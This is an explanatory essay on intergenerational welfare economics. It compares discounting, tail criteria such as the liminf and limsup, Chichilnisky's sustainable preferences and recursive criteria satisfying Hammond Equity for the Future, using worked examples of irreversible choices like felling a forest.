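# Ranking irreversible long-run futures when the distant outcome is uncertain

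## Utility streams, tails and outcomes that cannot be reversed

Welfare economists compare policies by how well people fare under them. When a policy affects every future generation, they need a rule for weighing early generations against late ones. Economists and philosophers have proposed many such rules but have not settled on one. Most of the rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into a single ranking. The choice of rule matters most when a decision irreversibly fixes the welfare of all later generations.

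Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives a simple example of a community that lives off a forest. If every generation cuts only what grows back, welfare stays at 0.25 forever. The community can instead hold back for n generations, at a welfare of 0.1 each, while the forest spreads a little. The next n generations then cut at full capacity and have a welfare of 1.0 each. By then the trees have died out, and all later generations get 0.

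Each of these futures is a *utility stream*, which is a list u0, u1, u2, ... of the welfare in each period or generation. The *tail* of a stream is what remains after removing any finite number of early periods. Felling the forest produces a tail of zeros however many years of plenty come first, because those years drop out once enough periods are removed. It also produces a *locked-in future*, a stream that from some date on stays at one level, or within one set of levels, whatever anyone later does. The standing forest is not locked in, because every generation that inherits it can still fell it. Welfare stays at 0.25 for ever only if every generation keeps the forest, whereas one round of felling is enough to lead to 0 for ever.

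Nobody expects humanity to last for ever, so the endless list idealises a very long one. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote an estimate of about 10 million future people for each person now alive, assuming the Earth stays habitable for 500 million years with a stable population of 10 billion. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, points out that an infinite horizon also spares the planner from making every choice depend on an unknown last date.

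Lauwers also holds population size constant and ignores how each generation divides its welfare among its members. Extinction can therefore appear only as a tail of zeros. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2020) instead lets population size vary, because climate change may threaten the existence of later generations as well as their consumption.

Welfare must also be comparable across generations, so that one generation can be called better off than another, and it must be bounded, here between 0 and 1. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) use the same scale in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* and think it loses little generality. Chichilnisky follows Kenneth Arrow in arguing that without a bound, a stream's total value can be as large as one likes, which breaks the usual requirement that small changes in a stream make only small changes in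 its value.

### Three ways to put a number on a stream

The *liminf* of a stream is the lowest level to which it keeps returning or coming close. To find it, we drop the first T periods and take the lowest level in what remains (strictly, the greatest lower bound, since a stream can sink towards a level without ever reaching it). As T grows, this number can only rise or stay the same, because fewer periods remain, and since welfare cannot exceed 1, it approaches a limit, which is the liminf. The *limsup* is the highest level to which the stream keeps returning or coming close. A planner who judges futures by the liminf uses the pessimistic tail criterion, and one who judges them by the limsup uses the optimistic one.

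The *discounted sum* counts every period, but each one a little less than the one before:

(1−β) × (u0 + β·u1 + β²·u2 + β³·u3 + ...), with β between 0 and 1.

The factor (1−β) makes the weights add up to 1, so a stream constant at 0.6 has the value 0.6. The examples below use β = 0.97 unless another value is given. With this β, the present period carries 3% of the total weight, and each later period carries 3% less weight than the one before it.

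The stream (0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, ...) alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 from the third entry on. Its liminf is 0.4 and its limsup is 0.8, since the 0 and the 0.9 each occur only once. Its discounted sum is about 0.59. For (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...), the liminf and limsup are both 0, although no generation gets 0, and the discounted sum is about 0.11. The liminf and limsup are equal exactly when a stream converges to a single level.

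Liminf and limsup depend only on the order of welfare levels, so stretching some parts of the welfare scale and compressing others doesn't change how they rank streams. *Intergenerational equity* (Chambers, 2009) derives both measures from a set of conditions that includes this invariance. A discounted sum trades one generation's gain against another's loss, so it also requires the sizes of gains and losses to be comparable.

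The discounted sum favours felling the forest. If x is βⁿ, the discount factor over the n generations of waiting, the felling plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9x − x². This peaks at 0.3025 when x is 0.45, while the standing forest is worth 0.25. A lower discount rate delays the end of the forest but does not prevent it. With β = 0.97, the best plan waits 26 generations and fells for the next 26. With β = 0.99, it waits 79 generations and fells for the next 79, and is worth practically the same.

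### Six test streams

Six streams are enough to separate most of the rules that economists have proposed. Periods count from 0.

| Name | Welfare | Discounted sum (β = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 for ever | 0.60 |
| Decline | 1.0 for 100 periods, then 0.1 for ever | 0.96 |
| Sacrifice | 0.3 for 100 periods, then 0.9 for ever | 0.33 |
| Alternating | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, ... | 0.59 |
| Mostly good | 1.0, except 0.2 at periods 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 0.89 |
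| Mostly bad | 0.2, except 1.0 at periods 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 0.31 |

Since 0.97 to the power 100 is about 0.048, the first 100 periods carry 95.2% of the weight and all later periods carry 4.8%. Decline is worth 0.952 × 1.0 + 0.048 × 0.1, or about 0.96, and sacrifice is worth 0.952 × 0.3 + 0.048 × 0.9, or about 0.33. Discounting ranks decline first, steady second and sacrifice last, the reverse of their order by long-run utility.

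Decline can rank first at any β below 1, because a long enough run of good periods at the start outweighs everything that follows. Chichilnisky calls this property a dictatorship of the present. At β = 0.99, decline still leads with 0.67, against 0.60 for steady and 0.52 for sacrifice. At β = 0.995, sacrifice comes first with 0.66, but decline leads again, with a value of 0.99, if the opening phase lasts 1,000 periods instead of 100.

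### From Ramsey's objection to Koopmans's axioms

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the article that founded the subject, the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. He had sounded more relaxed about it in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) suggest, crediting the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the rate for public decisions in the article.

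Without a discount factor, each of the six test streams has an infinite sum, and *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes that infinite sums cannot distinguish one stream from another. Ramsey avoided this problem by minimising the total amount by which a path falls short of "bliss", his term for the best obtainable level of enjoyment. His method works when some path reaches bliss or approaches it fast enough, but measured against a bliss of 1.0, all six test streams fall short by an infinite total. Even where the method worked, it called for very high saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Later in the same article he also worked out the discounted case.

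Economists have since turned his demand for equal treatment into conditions on a ranking. *Finite anonymity*, which Peter Diamond introduced in 1965, holds when swapping the welfare of finitely many generations leaves the ranking unchanged. Under this condition, (0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, ...) are equally good. Discounting violates it by ranking the second stream slightly higher because the 0.9 comes one period sooner.

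*Strong anonymity*, sometimes called infinite anonymity, extends this to any reordering, even one that moves infinitely many generations. The streams alternating, mostly good and mostly bad each contain infinitely many periods at 0.2 and infinitely many at 1.0, so any one of them can be reordered into any other, and strong anonymity makes all three equally good. Lauwers gives a more extreme example, in which a stream with 99% of the generations at the high level ties with a stream with only 1% at that level.

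The *Pareto condition* is an efficiency requirement under which a stream that is better for some generations and worse for none ranks higher. If period 5 of the steady stream rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a ranking that meets the condition must place the new stream above the old one. The discounted sum does this, but the liminf stays at 0.6 and so fails the condition. Weaker versions require the ranking to respond only when more generations gain: all of them, infinitely many, or, in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), a share of all generations that does not shrink to zero. The last two versions differ on the mostly good stream. Raising its bad periods to 1.0 benefits infinitely many generations, but only 20 of the first million, and the share keeps shrinking, so only the "infinitely many" version requires the ranking to respond. Any ranking that satisfies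 both finite anonymity and the Pareto condition either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or, as *Evaluating the Infinite* notes, depends on the axiom of choice, a mathematical principle that guarantees such a ranking exists without describing it.

*Stationarity* requires that if two streams share the first period, dropping that period does not change how they rank. Judging a stream by its worst-off generation breaks this rule: (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) ties with (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, ...), but once the shared 0.1 is dropped, the second ranks higher. Ramsey had already seen why a planner might care about stationarity. Suppose people in 1928 discounted at a high rate for the first fifty years and at a low rate after that. They would compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 with the same habits would compare them at the high rate and might overturn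 the plan. Asheim and colleagues explain that, with stationarity, successive generations can all use the same rule and still stick to the plans they inherit.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans built the case for discounting on this condition. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates, stationarity among them, imply a preference for having good things earlier, at least over broad classes of programmes. In a version from 1972, which Lauwers sets out, five postulates lead all the way to the discounted sum of some function of each period's consumption. Besides stationarity they are

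- continuity: small changes to a stream make only small changes to its rank;
- sensitivity: a change in the first period can sometimes matter;
- independence: how one weighs some periods against each other does not depend on levels elsewhere in the stream;
- monotonicity: a stream at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

Asheim and colleagues give the intuition. If the present generation gets, say, 3% of the total weight, the same rule gives the next generation 3% of the remaining 97%, and so on. The weights shrink geometrically, and no weight is left for the tail. The postulates do not fix β.

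Koopmans disliked this conclusion. In his 1965 contribution to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he wrote that mere numbers give no generation an edge over another, but that no utility function could combine this neutrality with the other properties economists relied on. Ten years later, in his Nobel lecture, he defended a positive discount rate on the ground that it merely withholds a permanently higher level of consumption from distant generations, because providing it would demand too much of the present. He called this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin". That is a fair defence of passing over the sacrifice stream, where early generations live at 0.3 so that later ones can have 0.9. It does not excuse decline, where early generations are rich at the expense of later ones. Lauwers replies more generally that the argument assumes a path that never falls.

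Nakamura (2025) writes in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* that discounting remains the most common way to evaluate policies that affect later generations, but that the priority it gives the present is hard to justify as fair.

### Weight, fluctuation and uncertainty

Arguments about long-run futures often run three questions together. An answer to any one of them leaves the other two open.

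Steady, decline and sacrifice isolate the question of how much the tail should count against the present. Each settles at a level that nobody disputes, so two people who rank them differently disagree only about the weight of the tails.

The alternating stream switches between 0.2 and 1.0 forever, so its tail never settles. Its liminf is 0.2, its limsup is 1.0 and its average is 0.6. The mostly good and mostly bad streams have the same liminf and limsup as the alternating stream, but the share of good periods tends to 100% in the mostly good stream and to zero in the mostly bad one. Even a planner who gave the present no weight and knew the whole stream in advance would have to decide which of these properties matter when valuing the tail.

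Suppose it is unknown which tail will come, because a single coin toss now will fix welfare for ever at either 0.2 or 1.0. In a second world, a fresh toss every period sets welfare at 0.2 or 1.0 for that period alone. Any given generation faces the same even odds in both worlds. In the first, the liminf is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0. In the second, both levels recur without end with probability one, so the liminf is 0.2 and the limsup is 1.0. The pessimistic criterion penalises lows that recur within one stream, so someone who accepts it may still be quite willing to gamble on the single toss. Someone who prefers to judge tails by their average may refuse that gamble, since losing it leaves every later generation at 0.2.

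## Sustainable preferences: giving the present and the tail each a say

The discounted sum gives the tail no weight, and the liminf gives the present none. Chichilnisky proposed ruling out both extremes and finding which criteria remain. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she illustrates the first extreme by calculating that, at a 5% discount rate, world output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today. A planner would therefore pay no more to save the Earth from destruction at that date than to buy an apartment. Her figure is too low, since discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a value by about 17,000, which reduces world output of $25 trillion to $1.4 billion. Over 400 years, however, the value would fall to about the price of an apartment.

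### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky states her axioms in terms of streams that one cuts in two and rejoins. Take any two streams u and v. A criterion is a *dictatorship of the present* if it ranks u above v exactly when there is some date N such that, for every K later than N,

(u for K periods, then any tail at all) ranks above (v for K periods, then any tail at all).

The two tails can differ, so u's opening may lead to ruin and v's to bliss without changing the order. A criterion is a *dictatorship of the future* if it ranks u above v exactly when there is some date N such that, for every K later than N,

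(any K periods at all, then the tail of u) ranks above (any K periods at all, then the tail of v).

Axiom 1 rules out a dictatorship of the present, and Axiom 2 rules out a dictatorship of the future. A *sustainable preference* satisfies both axioms and the Pareto condition, and it assigns a number to every bounded stream, so it can compare any two. Asheim and colleagues note that the Pareto condition makes Axiom 2 redundant. If streams u and v differ only in that the first generation is better off in u, the Pareto condition ranks u higher, but a dictatorship of the future could not, because the two tails are the same.

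The discounted sum fails Axiom 1. Suppose u's discounted sum exceeds v's by d. The periods after the first K have a total weight of β^K, and welfare lies between 0 and 1, so new tails can lower u's value and raise v's by at most β^K each. Once 2β^K is smaller than d, no new tails can reverse the order. With β = 0.97, the first 42 periods are enough to rank decline above steady. A society with 42 periods at 1.0 and then 0 forever scores 0.72, while one with 42 periods at 0.6 and then 1.0 forever scores 0.71.

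The liminf and the long-run average fail Axiom 2 because neither responds to changes in the first K periods. The liminf ignores those periods by definition. Changing K periods shifts an average over T periods by at most K/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Both measures rank sacrifice above steady, and would even if the opening phase lasted a million periods at welfare 0.

### The criteria that remain

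Chichilnisky's first theorem establishes that sustainable preferences exist, and her proof constructs one by adding a liminf to a discounted sum. The discounted sum rises whenever any generation gains, which secures the Pareto condition and Axiom 2. The liminf secures Axiom 1. If the two parts have equal weight, for example, 0.6 for ever beats 0.5 for ever, but 0.6 followed by zeros for ever loses to 0.5 followed by ones for ever, however late the switch.

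The theorem also lists earlier criteria that don't qualify. Ramsey's sum of shortfalls from bliss breaks down even for (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...), which approaches bliss, because the total shortfall 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. The overtaking criterion prefers the stream whose running total eventually stays ahead, so it can't rank two streams when the lead keeps switching between them. Judging a stream by its worst-off generation violates the Pareto condition, and so does judging it by how soon it reaches the point after which every generation has its basic needs met.

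Many sustainable preferences remain, and two further conditions narrow them down. One is continuity, as in Koopmans's postulates. The other is a stronger form of his independence: the rate at which one generation's welfare trades off against another's depends only on which generations they are, and not on how well off they are. Chichilnisky's second theorem states that every continuous, independent sustainable preference has the form

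W(u) = λ0·u0 + λ1·u1 + λ2·u2 + ... + φ(u),

where each weight λ is positive, the weights have a finite sum, and φ is a *purely finitely additive measure*, a term that depends only on the tail. The proof is short. Independence makes W linear, so it amounts to a way of spreading weight over sets of generations. A 1952 theorem by Kôsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt splits any such spread into a part made up of weights on single generations and a part that gives single generations nothing. By Axiom 1 the second part cannot be zero, and by Axiom 2 the first part cannot be zero either.

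If the total weight is scaled to 1 and the λs shrink geometrically, the criterion becomes

V(u) = θ × (discounted sum of u) + (1−θ) × (tail value of u).

The *present weight* θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The word "present" is loose because the discounted sum covers every generation, but with β = 0.97, nearly all of the sum's weight falls on the first hundred or so generations.

The theorem does not require the λs to shrink geometrically. Chichilnisky cites evidence, which she calls tentative, that people discount projects at 15% a year or more over the first five years, about 10% over ten years, 5% over thirty to fifty, and 2% over a hundred. She takes this as support for sustainable preferences, but it better supports a discount rate that falls with distance. Weights proportional to 1/t², for example, give a falling discount rate and have a finite sum, yet a planner who used them without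 a tail term would still have a dictatorship of the present.

Cost-benefit analysis values a project by putting a price on welfare or goods at each date. Such a list of prices can reproduce the weighted sum but not the tail term, because every price would have to be zero. Chichilnisky shows that there may therefore be no list of prices at which the best path under her criterion maximises present value.

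### What the tail term measures

A measure here assigns a share of the total weight to every set of generations, such as the first hundred, the even-numbered ones or all those after a given date. It is *finitely additive* if the combined share of any two non-overlapping sets is the sum of their separate shares. The weights in a discounted sum also add up across infinitely many non-overlapping sets, so the shares of the single generations sum to the whole. A purely finitely additive measure has no part that adds up across infinitely many sets. It assigns a share of zero to each generation and to any finite group of generations, but a share of 1 to all generations together.

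A measure that gives no weight to any finite set of periods assigns every convergent stream a tail value equal to its limit. For any margin, however small, the stream eventually stays within that margin of its limit. The finitely many periods before then carry no weight, so the weighted average also lies within that margin. Since this holds for every margin, the average equals the limit. The tail values of steady, decline and sacrifice are therefore 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 under every measure of this kind.

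The alternating stream can have any tail value from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on how the measure divides its weight between even and odd periods. The mostly good stream could still have a tail value of 0.2 if the measure put all its weight on periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The theorem allows this because its tail term, unlike a Banach limit, can change when a stream is shifted in time.

Lauwers (2010), in *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility*, gives an example in which even the share of generations never converges. The generations whose number begins with the digit 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199, and so on) make up 111 of the first 199 generations but only 111 of the first 999, and their share keeps swinging between about 5/9 and 1/9. A standard way of building the measure can assign them any share in that range. The share depends on a mathematical object that nobody can specify,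 because its existence rests on the axiom of choice.

Lauwers reports a proof that no method of constructing a purely finitely additive measure on the generations can avoid the axiom of choice. Any such measure yields a non-Ramsey set, which is known to be impossible to construct explicitly. He adds that economists often rely on such mathematics, for instance in proving that markets can support any efficient allocation. A planner, however, needs an explicit criterion to compute the best path.

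Lauwers suggests either applying the criterion only to streams that settle, or giving up independence and using the liminf or limsup as the tail term. Chichilnisky mistakenly lists the liminf among her examples of purely finitely additive measures. It is not additive, because the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) both have a liminf of 0, while their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), has a liminf of 1. A discounted sum plus a liminf still satisfies both of her axioms, but it falls outside the second theorem.

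### Steady, decline and sacrifice under the criterion

With β = 0.97, the criterion gives steady 0.6 whatever θ is. Decline gets 0.957θ + 0.1(1−θ), and sacrifice gets 0.329θ + 0.9(1−θ).

| Stream | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.55 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decline | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Sacrifice | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Sacrifice ranks first for θ below about 0.525, and decline ranks first for θ above about 0.583. Steady ranks first only between these thresholds, where the values of the three futures are close together.

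These thresholds follow from w, the share of the total weight that falls on the first 100 periods, which is θ(1−β^100). Compared with steady, sacrifice loses 0.3 in each of those periods and gains 0.3 afterwards, so it wins when w is below 1/2. Decline gains 0.4 early and loses 0.5 later, so it beats steady when w is above 5/9. A higher β moves weight out of the first 100 periods, so θ must be larger to keep w the same.

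| β | Sacrifice first | Steady first | Decline first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | θ below 0.503 | 0.503 to 0.559 | θ above 0.559 |
| 0.97 | θ below 0.525 | 0.525 to 0.583 | θ above 0.583 |
| 0.99 | θ below 0.789 | 0.789 to 0.876 | θ above 0.876 |
| 0.995 | any θ | never | never |

A planner with θ = 0.7 chooses sacrifice at β = 0.99 but decline at β = 0.97. Arguing about θ is therefore of little use until the parties agree on β and the length of a period.

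As the opening phase lengthens beyond 100 periods, w approaches θ and β matters less. For θ above 5/9, decline ranks first at any β if the plenty lasts long enough. For θ below 1/2, sacrifice ranks first however long the hardship lasts, even if a million generations live at 0.3 before the first one reaches 0.9. Most of those generations barely affect the ranking, because they come too late to have much weight in the discounted sum and too early to affect the tail. With β = 0.97, everything from period 200 onwards carries 0.23% of the discounted sum's weight. Chichilnisky writes that her criterion meets the economist Robert Solow's standard, that no generation should be favoured over any other, when one applies it to "present" and "future" generations, but the criterion does not meet that standard for the generations in between.

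In Chichilnisky's analogy with a finite number of generations, the weights decline over time, but the last generation gets an extra share. It is hard to see why that generation should get 40% of the weight just for being last. The rule makes more sense if welfare locks in early, because everyone born since the lock-in then has the same level of welfare as the last generation.

The forest is such a case. Keeping it is worth 0.25 at any θ. The best felling plan, worth 0.3025 under discounting alone, is now worth 0.3025θ, so keeping the forest is better if θ is below about 0.83. (Lauwers gets 0.80 for a version in which the two values are 0.20 and 0.25.) This threshold hardly depends on β, because the discounted value of felling hardly does. Chichilnisky uses a similar example to show how much the two criteria can differ. If a society must keep a minimum number of trees through an early period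 or lose the species later, the discounted and sustainable plans can differ in every late period, and no sequence of plans can then approach both. She considers the difference between the criteria most striking where choices are irreversible.

### Nothing in the axioms fixes θ

The criterion satisfies Axiom 1 at θ = 0.99, but it then ranks decline first, almost exactly as discounting does. A tail weight of 0.01 can overturn a ranking only when the discounted sums differ by about 0.01 or less. The axiom requires the tail to matter for some pair of streams but doesn't specify which. Chichilnisky wrote that her axioms had "a compelling minimal logic" but were by no means unique.

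In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) reports that Charles Perrings objected at a 2007 seminar that the criterion was harder to apply because nobody knew the weight on the long run, and that her colleague Peter Eisenberger had made a similar point for years. She replies that discounting also leaves its discount factor and utility function open. That is true, but people reveal something about their discount rates when they save and borrow, and no comparable market reveals the weight they place on the long run. Chichilnisky had earlier remarked that nobody alive has a stake in the welfare of people fifty generations from now.

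In her second reply, she derives the weight on the tail from a survival constraint. She argues that, for a renewable resource that overuse can wipe out, maximising discounted utility subject to the resource's long-run survival is equivalent to maximising a criterion with a tail term. The weight on that term equals the resource's marginal utility (the value of one more unit) on a path that narrowly avoids extinction.

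Among the test streams, a planner who uses the discounted sum but insists on a long-run level of at least 0.5 must reject decline and will choose steady over sacrifice, as would a planner with θ between 0.525 and 0.583. If the planner insists on at least 0.8, only sacrifice remains, which is also the choice for θ below 0.525. The constraint determines a range for θ, but only after someone has decided which long-run level is non-negotiable, which was the matter in dispute. The reply is most persuasive where people already agree on the constraint, as they may about the survival of a species.

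### Why later planners may overturn the plan

The criterion is not stationary. Asheim and colleagues compare (a, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) with (a, 0, 0, 1, 1, ...), taking β = 1/2 and θ = 3/4. The second stream is better by 1/16, but once the shared first period has passed, the first is better by 1/8. The ranking reverses because dropping that period doubles the first stream's advantage in discounted sum, from 1/4 to 1/2, while the second stream's advantage in the tail stays at 1.

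In general, a planner who compares streams that will begin k periods from now, with everything before that the same, acts as if the present weight were

θβ^k / (θβ^k + 1 − θ).

With θ = 0.6 and β = 0.97, the planner's choice among the three test streams depends on the number of periods, k, before the chosen stream begins. Decline ranks first if k is at most 2, steady if k is 3 to 10, and sacrifice if k is 11 or more. A planner who reapplies the same rule when the start date arrives switches to decline, so a society that plans this way keeps scheduling sacrifices but never makes them.

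Asheim and colleagues offer a way to understand the reversal. For streams that settle, the tail value is the limit of the discounted sum as β rises towards 1. The criterion therefore works like a committee in which a share θ of the votes belongs to someone with β = 0.97 and the rest to someone almost perfectly patient. The impatient member cares most about the near future, so they have more influence over choices that begin now than over choices that begin later.

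### Stationarity conflicts with fairness to the tail and to each generation

Asheim and colleagues prove that no numerical criterion can combine continuity, the Pareto condition, stationarity and Axiom 1, so a different formula would not solve the problem. Their result assumes that the tail matters for at least one pair of streams that settle. It is an open question whether the conflict remains if the tail need only matter for streams that never settle.

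The argument is short for streams with a constant opening. We can scale the criterion so that a constant stream at level c has the value c. Under stationarity, the value of a stream depends only on its first period and on the value of the rest. Suppose a stream has 0.6 for t periods and 1.0 for ever after. Each additional period at 0.6 lowers its value, which approaches some limit c. At this limit, adding another 0.6 in front changes nothing, so (0.6, c, c, ...) is as good as (c, c, c, ...). This would violate the Pareto condition if c were above 0.6, so c is 0.6. By the same reasoning, the value of a stream with 0.7 for t periods and 0 for ever after approaches 0.7. When t is large enough, the stream that ends at 0 therefore ranks above the one that ends at 1.0.

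Continuity is essential to this result. Without it, a rule could rank streams with infinite total welfare by their discounted sums, rank streams with finite total welfare by their totals, and place every infinite-total stream above every finite-total one. This rule is stationary and counts as a sustainable preference under Chichilnisky's definition. But all six test streams have infinite totals, so it ranks them exactly as discounting does, with decline first. Asheim and colleagues conclude that the axioms are too weak on their own and that the characterisation theorem gets its strength from continuity.

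Their other main result, on equal treatment, is that no numerical criterion satisfies stationarity and finite anonymity together with three further conditions. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra had shown in 2003 that no numerical criterion satisfies both the Pareto condition and finite anonymity, with or without stationarity. To isolate the role of stationarity, Asheim and colleagues replace the Pareto condition with two much weaker ones. A stream never becomes worse when someone gains, and if everyone is at the same level, lowering the first generation's level makes the stream worse. They also assume that the value of a constant stream changes without jumps over some range of levels.

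The proof starts from a stream that has a low first period and is exactly as good as some constant stream. Suppose, for example, that (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, ...) is as good as 0.7 in every period.

1. By stationarity, placing 0.7 in front of both keeps them equal, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, ...) is also as good as 0.7 for ever.
2. By finite anonymity, so is (0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, ...).
3. This makes (0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, ...) as good as (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, ...), and by stationarity the shared 0.2 can go.
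4. What remains is that (0.7, 0.8, 0.8, ...) is as good as 0.8 for ever, although the first generation is worse off.

The same contradiction arises with other numbers. If stationarity is dropped instead, the remaining conditions are compatible. One criterion that meets them discounts generations by their rank from worst-off to best-off rather than by date. Chichilnisky's criterion violates stationarity but still does not satisfy finite anonymity, because it contains a discounted sum.

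### Keeping the plan or keeping the rule

Without stationarity, a society must choose between *time consistency*, under which later generations rank the rest of the streams as the first generation did, and *time invariance*, under which each generation applies the same rule from its own date. This is because any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third.

Time consistency means that θ shrinks as the plan ages. If θ starts at 0.6 with β = 0.97, it falls to about 0.07 after 100 periods, and eventually only the tail counts. People living late in the plan would have to accept almost no weight for themselves because of when their ancestors started it.

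Under time invariance, a planner who foresees the reversals looks for the best plan that later generations will follow. Asheim and colleagues study this in a growth model where each generation divides output between its own welfare and capital for the next. No best path exists, because it is always better to put off caring about the tail a little longer. If each generation considers only the capital it inherits, one equilibrium is for everyone to maximise the discounted sum. Later generations will then bring capital to the same long-run level whatever the current one does, so no generation can affect the tail, and the tail term doesn't affect anyone's choice.

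In better equilibria, each generation can keep capital above a higher level as long as all earlier ones have done so, and a single breach sends everyone back to the discounted path. Because a breach would lower the tail, each generation has a reason to avoid one. Asheim and colleagues caution that, with so many equilibria available, the principles for choosing among them need careful thought. They deny that a non-stationary criterion is irrational, provided that whoever uses it knows about the reversals and plans for them.

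When the choice is irreversible, a single generation can reduce the tail to zero by felling the forest. If θ is below about 0.83, a generation will keep the forest if it expects its successors to do the same. If it expects one of them to fell the forest, the tail will be zero whatever it does, so it will choose based on the discounted sum alone.

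## Sustainable recursive welfare functions: priority to a worse-off future

Chichilnisky's criterion satisfies the Pareto condition but not stationarity. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2012), by Geir Asheim, Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden, characterises a family of criteria that keeps stationarity and weakens the Pareto condition instead. These criteria have no separate tail term. They protect the future by allowing the present to take priority only when it is worse off than the future.

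### Today's utility and the value of the rest

If a ranking is continuous and stationary, a planner can work out the value V of a stream from just two numbers, today's utility u0 and the value V′ of everything that follows:

V = g(u0, V′).

The function g is called the *aggregator*. Stationarity lets g depend on the continuation only through its value, because two continuations that are equally good on their own stay equally good after the same first period. For the discounted sum with β = 0.97, the aggregator is 0.03·u0 + 0.97·V′, so one period at 1.0 followed by 0.6 forever is worth 0.03 + 0.582, or 0.612.

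Koopmans set up this framework in 1960, and its aggregator need not be a weighted average. In his 1965 study-week paper, he pointed out that the framework allows the discount factor to rise or fall with the level of a constant path. A society living at 0.8 for ever could then be either more patient or less patient than one living at 0.3 for ever.

Asheim and colleagues derive the properties g must have under continuity, stationarity, monotonicity and restricted dominance (the weak condition that lowering the first generation's level makes a constant stream worse). Again we can scale the criterion so that a constant stream at level c has the value c. Then g rises with V′ and never falls when u0 rises. It equals V′ when today is exactly as well off as the future, and is below V′ when today is worse off. These properties do not determine how much today's surplus should count when today is better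 off than the future. The discounted sum gives that surplus a weight of 3%.

### Hammond Equity for the Future

Compare two streams:

(0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, ...) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, ...).

From the first stream to the second, the present generation gives up 0.3, every later generation gains 0.1, and the present generation is still the best off. *Hammond Equity for the Future* requires that such a sacrifice never make the stream worse. In general, if a > b > d > c, then (b, d, d, ...) is at least as good as (a, c, c, ...). Lauwers states a stricter version, in which the sacrifice makes the stream better. The name comes from the economist Peter Hammond, whose original condition concerns a conflict between two individuals. Here the conflict is between the present generation and all later generations.

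An undiscounted sum would also approve the sacrifice, since infinitely many gains of 0.1 outweigh any single loss. But it would also approve reducing the present generation to 0 to raise everyone else from 0.80 to 0.81. Hammond Equity for the Future does not apply to that case, because the present would end up worse off than the people it helps. Discounting violates the condition when the future's gain is small. With β = 0.97, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, ...) has a value of 0.318, while (0.4, 0.301, 0.301, ...) has a value of only 0.304.

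The condition looks modest, but together with monotonicity it removes the present's surplus altogether. Take the stream (1.0, 0.1, 0.1, ...).

1. By monotonicity, it is at least as good as 0.1 for ever.
2. By Hammond Equity for the Future, it is no better than (0.102, 0.101, 0.101, ...).
3. By monotonicity, that stream is no better than 0.102 for ever.
4. The same argument works with 0.1002 and 0.1001, and with numbers as close to 0.1 as we like.

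The stream is therefore worth exactly 0.1, and the first generation's extra 0.9 adds nothing. By stationarity, this holds for any continuation worth 0.1, constant or not. The aggregator must equal V′ whenever u0 is at least V′.

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden use Hammond Equity for the Future to axiomatise the whole class of recursive criteria with this property. They also prove that such criteria exist in general, which is not obvious because a recursive formula on an infinite stream has no last period to start from.

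### Which of Koopmans's conditions has to go

Koopmans's independence postulate has several parts. One of them survives here: the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the opening they share. Another part requires that the ranking of two openings not depend on the continuation they share, and Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden single out a separability condition of this kind as ethically questionable. Lauwers passes on an example of Asheim's from 2010:

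- (0, 0.75, 1, 1, ...) against (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, ...)
- (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, ...) against (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, ...)

The openings are the same in both comparisons. In the first, the generation at 0.75 is the second worst off in its stream, which is some reason to favour it. In the second, it is the best off, and its gain comes from lowering another generation to 0. Someone could reasonably prefer the left-hand stream in the first comparison and the right-hand stream in the second, but independence forbids this combination.

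The class also violates the Pareto condition, since a gain to a generation that is already better off than its future leaves the value unchanged. This lets the class avoid the conflict between stationarity and Chichilnisky's Axiom 1. A stream that starts at 0.7 and ends at 0 has a value of 0, however long it stays at 0.7.

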